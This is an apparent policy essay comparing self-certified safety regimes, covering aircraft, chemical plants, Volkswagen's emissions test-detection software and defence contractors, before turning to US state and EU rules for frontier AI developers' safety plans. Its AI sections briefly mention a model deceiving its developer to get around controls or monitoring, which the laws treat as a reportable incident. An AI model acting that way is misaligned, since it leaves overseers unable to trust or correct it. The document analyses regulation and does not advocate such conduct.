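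Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's inquiry, published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" in its analysis, and had not made this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. The defence firm QinetiQ, which the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, gave its support without properly reading the reports. Haddon-Cave thought that all three organisations had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

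He considered this a general problem. In his account, safety cases had become long and hard to read, and firms often paid consultants to write them, with little input from the people who operated the equipment. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion, so they should try to show that it is unsafe. Several AI developers now write their own safety cases, which are open to the same objection.

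Defenders of safety cases reply that Nimrod's was a bad one. They argue that a competent reader would have rejected it after seeing that most of its hazards were open or unclassified, and that a checklist written by the same people on the same assumption would also have missed the fire risk. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the people who run the equipment write them.

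The Nimrod also had no outside regulator. The Ministry of Defence operated the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and decided whether to accept it, whereas an offshore operator has to convince an agency that gains nothing from the platform's output. Britain created a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010, partly to fix this. The lack of an outside regulator matters, but QinetiQ was an outsider too, and its formal independence didn't help because it didn't look hard enough. The value of a safety case seems to depend on how hard someone with the power to reject it looks for faults.

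### Aircraft: the manufacturer's staff sign for the government

The FAA must certify every new aircraft design before an airline can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check each part itself, so for decades it has delegated much of the work to private individuals and, since a 2005 rule, to units inside manufacturers. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that each system meets the rules. Employees in the authorised unit then review the tests and analyses and make many of the compliance findings on the FAA's behalf. The manufacturer pays their salaries, and until recently it could choose them without the FAA approving each one. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

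Delegated certification has a better safety record than its critics sometimes acknowledge. From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of a US airliner killed more than one passenger. Pilots, airlines, air-traffic controllers and accident investigators also contributed to this record, but it is hard to argue that delegated certification regularly produces dangerous aircraft.

Boeing's 737 MAX was the main exception. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which in some conditions changed how the aircraft handled as the nose rose. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down, using a reading from only one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA engineers responsible for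 the aircraft didn't learn of the change. By then the FAA had delegated almost nine in ten of the project's certification plans to Boeing.

In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings, and the aircraft's software repeatedly forced the nose down until the plane hit the sea. In March 2019 the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

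A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and counter a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged that the result would be catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised staff, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need.

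Delegation failed here in more than one way. Boeing's technical pilots misled the FAA, the authorised employees didn't pass on what they knew, and the FAA had handed over so much of the work that it was poorly placed to notice.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee who joins a large manufacturer's unit. Managers who interfere with those employees face penalties, and manufacturers must disclose information about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA can delegate findings on a critical new design feature, it must review the assumptions behind that feature itself.

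Staff have continued to face pressure. In February 2024 an expert group set up under the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate but hadn't eliminated them. The previous month, a panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had reinstalled it without four bolts. The FAA capped production of the model at 38 a month and later raised the limit to 42. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee had allegedly pressed a member of the unit to sign off an aircraft that the member thought did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

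Later that month the FAA gave back some of the authority it had taken from Boeing. FAA inspectors had issued the final airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX since 2019, but from late September 2025 they and Boeing's staff issued the certificates in alternate weeks.

### Who checks, who pays and who can stop the work

| Regime | Who writes the plan | Who checks it | Who picks and pays the checker | Can the regulator stop work? |
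|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical plants | Plant owner | The owner's own auditor every three years; from May 2027, an outside auditor after an accident, unless EPA changes the rule | Owner picks and pays | Yes, but EPA generally has to seek an injunction; no approval needed to start |
| US offshore operators | Operator | Accredited outside firm at least every three years, sometimes with the operator's staff on the team | Operator picks and pays | Yes, it can shut down a platform; the safety system needs no prior approval |
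| British offshore installations | Operator or rig owner | The regulator assesses the safety case; an independent verifier examines critical equipment | Regulator picks its assessors and charges the operator; operator picks and pays the verifier | Yes, by refusing the case or by prohibition notice |
| US aircraft designs | Manufacturer | The manufacturer's authorised employees, with the FAA checking what it keeps for itself | Manufacturer picks and pays; the FAA now approves each person | Yes, by refusing a certificate or grounding the aircraft |

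Operators nearly always pay for the outside check and usually choose who does it, which creates much the same conflicts of interest as in financial auditing. The regimes differ more in what happens if the regulator does nothing. A British offshore platform cannot operate and a new aircraft design cannot enter service without approval, so the firm has to produce enough evidence to get it. An American chemical plant or offshore safety system can keep operating unless the government finds enough evidence to intervene.

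Even a regulator with that evidence may hesitate once the equipment is in use. In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already issued a warning to pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the fleet only in March 2019, three days after the second crash and after most other countries had done so.

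## When a firm's own declaration can be trusted

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA knew that something was wrong. But most breaches of a safety plan cause no accident for years, if ever, and until one happens the regulator may have little to go on except the firm's own declaration. Whether the regulator should believe it depends on what the firm would lose by lying and whether the firm itself knows the truth.

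### The penalty and the chance of getting caught

Economists usually begin with a firm that weighs only money. Call the cost of complying with a rule c, the chance that someone detects a violation p, and the penalty F. The firm complies if

c ≤ p × F

or in words, if compliance costs no more than the average penalty it can expect for a violation. Take a chemical plant whose safety plan commits it to $2 million of work. If the regulator would catch four out of five plants that skipped the work, p is 0.8 and a penalty of $2.5 million is enough. If it would catch only one in twenty, p is 0.05 and the penalty has to be $40 million.

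The chance of detection depends on how often inspectors look and how often they recognise a violation when they see one. An agency that inspects half of all plants but recognises only a tenth of the violations there has a p of 0.05. American meat plants had this problem even with inspectors permanently on site. False alarms also weaken deterrence, as Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. If inspectors catch 60% of violators but also wrongly penalise 10% of compliant firms, compliance lowers a firm's risk of a penalty by only 50 percentage points, so the formula should use 0.5.

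Large penalties cost the government almost nothing to threaten, but they can make up for rare inspections only to a limited extent, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns and legislatures often set a much lower cap. California's SB 53 limits the civil penalty to $1 million per violation. A developer that could save $2 million by a single violation, and that weighed only the fine against the savings, would break the law even if it was certain that the Attorney General would find out.

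Taken literally, the formula also implies more cheating than inspectors find. EPA inspected oil-storage sites about once every 500 years, and a typical settlement was at most $2,500, so an owner who ignored the rule could expect to pay no more than about $5 a year, far less than the cost of a dike. Yet nearly half of the sites EPA inspected complied. Owners evidently have other reasons to comply. A leaking tank loses oil they have paid for, a spill can lead to lawsuits, and many people obey the law because it is the law. The financial reasons are weaker when most of the harm would fall on strangers, or when the accident is so unlikely that the managers who skipped the precaution will probably have retired before it happens.

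### A discount for confessing

Regulators can also ask firms to report their own violations in return for a lower penalty. Kaplow and Shavell worked out how much lower it has to be. A firm that confesses pays a reduced penalty, r, for certain. A firm that stays silent pays F, but only if someone catches it. If it weighs only money, it confesses when

r ≤ p × F

A firm facing a 5% chance of detection and a $40 million penalty will confess if doing so reduces the penalty to $2 million or less, a discount of at least 95%.

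Their main result is that confession can save the government money without weakening deterrence. Imagine 1,000 firms, of which 200 break a rule, and a regulator that inspects 5% of firms at $50,000 a visit. Without confessions, it makes 50 visits, which cost $2.5 million. If it sets the reduced penalty equal to p × F, the 200 violators confess and it needs to inspect only 5% of the other 800, which takes 40 visits and costs $2 million. Violators still pay the same amount on average, so no additional firm has a reason to break the rule.

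The discount can't replace detection, though. A firm that breaks the rule can choose whichever is smaller, the reduced fine for confessing (r) or the expected fine for staying silent (p × F). If the chance of detection falls to 1%, no firm will pay more than $400,000 to confess, and any violation that saves more than that is worth committing. A generous amnesty has a similar effect. If firms pay nothing when they confess, they can break the rule and keep whatever they gained before confessing.

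Real firms often stay silent even where a regulator offers a discount. Kaplow and Shavell thought the discounts were frequently too small, given how unlikely detection was. Some firms underestimate the penalty or their chance of getting caught, while others know they are harder to catch than most. A firm may also not realise it has broken a rule, perhaps because it doesn't know the law covers a chemical it uses.

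### Concealed failures and undiscovered ones

This last possibility matters a great deal for safety plans. Some hidden failures are concealed, meaning that people in the firm know about them and outsiders don't. For example, some of Boeing's authorised employees knew about the simulator result, but the FAA didn't. Others are undiscovered, even by the firm. Nobody who signed the Nimrod's safety case seems to have understood that fuel could reach a hot pipe.

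Both are harder for a regulator to deal with than an accident. When a tank bursts, investigators know something has happened and only need to establish who was responsible. To find a hidden failure, they have to examine firms one by one, including many that have done nothing wrong.

Penalties and inspections can deter concealment, and whistleblowers can be especially useful because they already know where to look. If four people know about a violation and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 19%, rising to 92% if 50 people know. In practice the chances aren't independent, because colleagues who share a manager and a bonus scheme tend to stay silent together. Still, a large firm will find it harder to keep a secret if the law protects or rewards employees who reveal it.

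None of this exposes a failure that nobody at the firm has discovered, since there is no secret to reveal. The person who signs the declaration can be honest and still be wrong. Harsher penalties for lying won't help, and they may make things worse if they apply only to firms that knew of the problem.

Suppose a thorough search of a plant costs $200,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a defect that would cost $2 million to repair. Including the possible repair, the search costs $400,000 on average. If the law punishes only firms that knew about their defects, a firm that doesn't look saves that money and faces no penalty. Now suppose the law punishes every defect the regulator finds, the regulator finds one in twenty, and the penalty is $40 million. This is just enough to make a firm repair a defect it knows about. But a firm that hasn't looked has only a one-in-ten chance of having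 the defect, so it expects to pay $200,000 in penalties, and not looking is still cheaper. The penalty would have to be $80 million to make the search worthwhile. If the chance of a defect were one in a hundred, the penalty would have to be $440 million.

These sums leave out what an accident would cost the firm itself, which gives many firms a reason to look for problems. But they show why a penalty large enough to make a firm fix known problems can be far too small to make it search for unknown ones. SB 53's good-faith exemption may further weaken the incentive to search, because a developer that has never tested for a problem can more easily say it believed there wasn't one. How much the exemption protects such a developer will depend on whether courts think it reasonable not to have tested.

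The more direct remedy is to require firms to search for hazards, and to specify the search closely enough that a careless one counts as a violation. A second team may find what the first one missed, especially if it uses different methods and doesn't share the first team's assumptions. QinetiQ's endorsement of the Nimrod safety case showed that being outside the firm is not enough.

### What firms found when they had to plan

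Planning laws require firms to look for improvements, and there is reasonably good evidence that they can work. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that made manufacturers plan how to control toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants that had to plan with those that did not, using data from just over 31,000 plants. The total weight of toxic chemicals released fell more at plants under planning laws. These plants were also more likely to engage in source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of treating it afterwards.

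The effect was large in an earlier version of the research, which Coglianese and Nash (2005) describe in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. Facilities subject to the laws reduced their toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable facilities elsewhere. Bennear argues that planning has this effect because it changes decisions inside the plant and leads firms and regulators to share information. A plant manager who has to list every use of a solvent may notice one the plant doesn't need.

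The plants measured and reported their own releases, so some of the reported fall may not have been real. A plant has to report a chemical to the federal Toxics Release Inventory only if it handles more than a threshold amount, so a manager can sometimes make the figures look better by keeping the amount just below it. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a paper on pollution-prevention plans, notes more generally that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. But creative reporting is unlikely to explain the whole difference between states, because plants in states without planning laws had the same thresholds and much the same reasons to look clean.

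The laws also required more than a firm's signature. In Massachusetts a state-authorised planner had to certify each plan, and the federal inventory made every plant's reported releases public. Bennear's results are therefore good evidence for making firms plan, but they can't show how large the effect would have been without certification and public reporting.

Results from other schemes were less encouraging. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Managers at those facilities reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at facilities without such systems, but no significant difference on other measures. In an EPA programme for metal finishers, more than 300 firms signed up to ambitious goals and pollution fell, but many of the improvements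 predated the programme.

At the conference on which Coglianese and Nash based their review, several participants doubted that a planning requirement could change much unless it changed managers' attitudes or gave them a strong incentive. Otherwise a firm could set up a management system and follow it without real commitment. Many also thought that the largest environmental improvements needed heavy investment, which firms would be unlikely to make merely because they had written a plan. A planning law is probably best at getting firms to find cheap improvements that nobody had looked for.

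### Firms that turned themselves in

Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has offered something close to Kaplow and Shavell's bargain. A firm that finds a violation through its own audits, promptly reports it, fixes it and takes steps to prevent another can have its penalty reduced or waived. It also has to keep auditing itself. The policy doesn't cover violations that caused serious harm or were similar to ones the firm committed in the previous few years, so a firm can't keep breaking the same rule and avoid penalties by reporting it each time. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

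Most of the violations that firms confessed seem to have been fairly minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared them with the violations that EPA found through its ordinary enforcement. The confessed violations were more likely to concern reporting, such as a failure to file a form. The formula for confession roughly predicts this. EPA can discover a missing form from its own records but may never hear of an unrecorded leak, so a firm has more reason to confess to the missing form.

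Even when a firm reports only a minor violation, the report can be a sign that it has started to look after its plant. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested this with 688 facilities that had self-reported violations. They matched each one with facilities in the same industry that had the same recent history of inspections, violations and enforcement but had not self-reported any violations. They followed all 19,986 facilities in the sample from two years before the self-report to up to five years after it.

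They measured safety by the number of abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured or overfilled tank. After a facility confessed, its expected number of abnormal releases fell by 20% relative to the comparison group, or about 0.35 a year against a sample average of 1.7. The improvement came from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. Among past violators, releases fell by only 7%, which could easily have been chance.

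EPA and state inspectors responded by visiting the facilities that reported their own violations 17% less often. Again, the whole effect came from facilities with clean records, which had 23% fewer inspections, while past violators saw no detectable reduction. Inspectors therefore seem to have reduced scrutiny where it was justified. The published version of the study, from 2011, reached the broadly similar conclusion that firms that reported violations went on to improve both their compliance and environmental performance.

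Toffel and Short argue that a confession is informative because the firm has to run an audit programme and then draw the regulator's attention to something it did wrong, which a firm with worse things to hide might not risk. A signed statement that all is well requires neither step, so honest and dishonest firms can both sign it. If Toffel and Short are right, a regulator should be more inclined to believe a declaration that lists specific faults than one that reports none.

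This is the strongest result here in favour of relying on firms to police themselves, but it has weaknesses. The facilities chose to confess, and a new manager who cared about safety might have caused both the confession and the improvement. The firms also supplied the data on releases. And if confessions bring fewer inspections, they lower the chance of detection that made firms confess. With 17% fewer inspections, a detection probability (p) of 0.05 would fall to about 0.04, and the penalty needed to deter a firm from skipping $2 million of safety work would rise from $40 million to about $48 million. A regulator can accept that for a firm with a good record, but it still has to make some inspections.

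### Responsible Care: a signature with nothing behind it

The American chemical industry tried self-certification without a regulator. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's reputation suffered, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed it favourably. In 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. Members had to follow six codes containing over 100 management practices, such as those for preventing pollution and running plants safely, but they set their own targets.

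Every year each firm assessed its own progress, and the chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. Nobody outside the firm had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so for that reason when King and Lenox (2000) wrote *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

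King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical's emissions by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is much worse than a pound of alcohol. They then compared each facility's weighted emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business, because large plants emit more than small ones.

Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. That isn't necessarily bad, since those firms have the most to learn. But members did not improve faster than non-members, and on some measures they improved more slowly. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members improved at about the same rate as before the programme existed.

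It is less clear that the programme made its members worse. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This method can detect little when few firms join or leave, as was the case here. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. The safest conclusion is that several years of annual declarations signed by chief executives did not make members cut emissions any faster than non-members.

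One likely reason is that careless firms could use membership to hide poor performance. If every firm signs the same codes and no outsider can tell which ones follow them, a poor performer gets the same reputation as a good one, at little cost. King and Lenox thought that preventing this would require penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the firms and can find out what they are doing.

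The nuclear industry's scheme, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, contrasts with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The institute had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Twice it passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which then inspected the plant and, in one case, ordered it to shut down. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute also had fewer firms to watch, and regulation shielded those firms from much of the competition that might have tempted them to cut corners.

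The firms that reported their own violations to EPA were more like the nuclear plants, in that they were vouching for themselves to an agency that could inspect and fine them. The chemical association could not inspect or fine its members, and antitrust law restricts how far competitors can punish each other. The association later required members to have their management systems externally verified.

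King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law already required chemical plants to publish their emissions. They noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Without such figures, a scheme that achieves nothing may be indistinguishable from one that works.

### Volkswagen: when the check is predictable

Volkswagen's diesel cars show that even a very large penalty may not deter a lie. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer tests it in a laboratory and sends the results to EPA, which certifies the model after repeating only some of the tests. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test by signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the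 legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

EPA could have repeated all of Volkswagen's tests without finding the problem, because it used the same published procedure, which the software would have recognised. The evidence came from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit that hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. In May 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit.

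For a year, Volkswagen answered regulators' questions by blaming technical faults. It recalled the cars, but their emissions stayed high. EPA and California's air regulator then made it clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. This threat led Volkswagen to admit the deception within a few months, in September 2015.

By the formula, Volkswagen should have complied. EPA could seek up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 482,000 cars it initially counted. Even if a compliant pollution-control system had cost $1,000 per car, complying would have been cheaper unless the chance of detection was below 2.7%. The scandal has since cost the company more than €30 billion worldwide.

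Perhaps the people responsible thought their chance of getting caught was that low, and they had some grounds to, since the software went undetected for about six years. But an engineer who has promised a clean and cheap diesel engine by a certain date may also worry more about missing the date than about a fine that shareholders will pay years later. This is a reason to make a named person sign and to penalise that person if the statement is knowingly false. Courts can punish individuals in such cases, as American courts did when they sent two Volkswagen employees to prison.

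The case should also lower expectations of whistleblowers. Many people at Volkswagen knew about the software, but the employee who finally told California's officials, against his supervisors' instructions, did so in August 2015, more than a year after the road tests became public. For a deliberate deception like this one, the useful check was a measurement that Volkswagen had not prepared for, taken in ordinary driving conditions.

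### Defence contractors: from self-scoring to outside assessment

Weak computer security is a typical hidden failure. A contractor can run a badly protected network for years without a break-in, or fail to notice one that happens. The US Department of Defense long relied on contractors' own word about their security, but recently decided that this isn't enough for many of them.

Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information had until the end of 2017 to implement 110 security requirements, such as controls on who can log in. In effect, they promised to do so when they accepted a contract. In 2019 the Defense Department's Inspector General examined a small group of contractors and found that they had not implemented the requirements consistently. Some didn't require a second proof of identity at login or enforce strong passwords, and some had left known weaknesses unrepaired.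 A 2023 summary of the office's later work listed many of the same faults. The contractors were not a random sample, so these audits can't establish how common the problem was. But the faults were basic, and any competent reviewer would have noticed them.

From late 2020, the department required most of these contractors to score themselves and enter the result in a government database. A firm scores 110 if it meets all 110 requirements and loses points for each one it misses, down to a minimum of minus 203. The score is still the firm's own assessment, even though a precise number looks more trustworthy than a general promise.

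In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that the true score was minus 142. The company may have believed its own score for the eighteen months before that, but afterwards it concealed the failure. It did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case, which a whistleblower had started.

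The whistleblower used the False Claims Act, which lets someone who exposes fraud against the federal government sue on its behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%. The Justice Department has reached several other settlements over contractors' cybersecurity through such suits. In one, it alleged that the Georgia Institute of Technology had reported a score of 98 for a system that didn't exist. The university's affiliated research corporation paid $875,000 in 2025 without admitting liability.

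These cases have probably made executives more careful about what they sign. They can't do much about a contractor that has misunderstood the requirements and has never hired a consultant who could correct it. Such a firm will keep scoring itself too highly by mistake, and anyone able to exploit the error to steal the information won't report it.

The department's answer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. Its first version, announced in 2020, would have required every contractor it covered to get an outside certificate. After complaints about the cost to small firms, the department scaled this back in 2021. The final rules have three levels:

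| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | Usually an accredited outside firm, every three years; for some contracts, the contractor |
| 3 | Sensitive information on the most important programmes | 134 | Government assessors, every three years, after an outside certificate at Level 2 |

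The department expected a little under two-thirds of contractors to be at Level 1 and about a third to need an outside certificate at Level 2. It planned to let only about 2% assess themselves against the full 110 requirements. As with the oil-spill rule, the government still accepts a firm's own signature where a false signature would do limited harm.

CMMC started to appear in new contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly as self-assessments. Under the rules, the second phase starts on 10 November 2026, when outside certificates become a normal condition of new contracts involving sensitive information. The requirement is due to apply to all relevant contracts from November 2028. It is therefore too early to say whether the certificates will be more accurate than the scores they replace.

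Even after a contractor is certified, a senior official must affirm every year that the firm still meets the requirements, because its network can change a great deal in the three years between assessments.

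## What AI developers' safety plans must contain

The state laws for AI developers list ten topics that a safety plan must cover, but the developer decides most of what it will promise on each. These laws are much looser than the rules for defence contractors that score their own computer security, which must be checked against 110 specific requirements.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported that it mirrors the two earlier laws. Much of the wording is identical.

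### The ten topics

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they test models against those thresholds, and what mitigations they apply as a result. They must also describe how they review those mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

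The developer must also explain how it uses outside assessors, responds to serious incidents, and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must explain how it protects the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Finally, the developer must explain how it uses recognised standards, how it updates the plan, and how its internal governance makes sure staff follow it.

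The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, covers the same ten topics. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. An official might be able to use New York's wording to reject a vague plan.

Under the California and New York laws, only large frontier developers need a plan. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that breaks these rules faces no fine under either law.

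None of the three laws requires an executive to sign the plan, although someone must sign the plan at a meat plant or a small oil-storage site. Instead, the company as a whole is responsible for it. New York requires a large developer to file a statement every two years that lists its main owners and three contact people, but the contacts only have to take officials' questions and don't vouch for anything. Illinois will require a signature from 2028, but from the outside auditor that each large developer must hire by then. After Volkswagen, it seems a mistake not to hold a named person accountable for the plan.

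### Publishing, changing and redacting the plan

The developer publishes the plan on its website and reviews it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow the plan.

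A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Presumably the Attorney General could demand the full text in an investigation. The public can't tell whether a developer removed instructions for an attack or an embarrassing test result.

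Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer in California can choose a different schedule on its own, but in New York and Illinois officials must approve it.

### Reporting incidents

The laws define four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury resulting from the theft or alteration of model weights, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

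Only the fourth kind of incident covers a hidden failure before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anybody, the developer would generally have no duty to report the theft under these definitions. California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. All three states require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

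California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers or violations, which matters because a developer's own staff are likely to notice a breach first. New York's act has no equivalent section.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan required from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
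| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year, from 2027 |
| First annual incident report to legislators | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York in an earlier text of the bill |

The penalties cover a missing or inadequate document, a materially false or misleading statement, an unreported incident, and a failure to follow the plan. The Illinois figures come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also penalised a developer for not commissioning its audit. The enacted version takes effect in January 2027, and most of the developer's duties, such as reporting incidents, start then, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start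 in January 2028.

### A weak plan that the developer follows perfectly

All three laws refer to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and let the developer choose them. Suppose one company considers a model dangerous once it can help a biology graduate reproduce a known pathogen, and another only once it can design a new pathogen unaided. A model that could do the first but not the second would trigger extra safeguards only at the first company. Both companies would comply with the law if they followed their plans and described them honestly.

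The penalties may even favour weaker plans. A developer that promises to hold back a model until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards risks a fine if it releases the model early, whereas a promise to consider outside testing where appropriate is hard to break. It isn't clear how courts would treat such language. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation under SB 53 remains legally uncertain.

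A developer can also change a plan it finds inconvenient. The law requires it to publish a justification, but no one has to accept the justification. The owner of a large oil-storage site, by contrast, needs an engineer to certify a technical change to a spill plan.

New York originally went further. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their safety plans allowed it. Before the bill took effect, a 2026 amendment replaced its entire text with one modelled on California's and dropped that prohibition.

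### The European version

The European Union's AI Act also relies on plans that developers write themselves, but it gives the regulator a stronger basis for overseeing them. The Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and can show compliance by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

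The safety chapter requires a framework much like the American ones, but gives the developer less choice about what to include. The developer must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, it must define measurable tiers of risk, decide for itself which tiers are acceptable and explain why, and leave a safety margin. If a model's risk isn't acceptable, the developer must reduce it to an acceptable level before going ahead.

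Signatories send an unredacted copy of the framework to the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, within five business days of confirming it, though they may redact the public version. They also send a report on each model by the time they release it. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, even if no one has been hurt.

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $900 million, compared with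 $1 million for a violation in California.

The EU relies more on a regulator that can question the plan, while the states rely more on the public's ability to read it. In principle, the European approach is better at addressing whether a plan is adequate. Whether it is better in practice will depend on how often the AI Office, which has a small staff, challenges a developer's choice of tiers.

### From a threshold to a release

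OpenAI, for example, chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few areas in which models could create new risks of severe harm, and sets capability levels for them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets.

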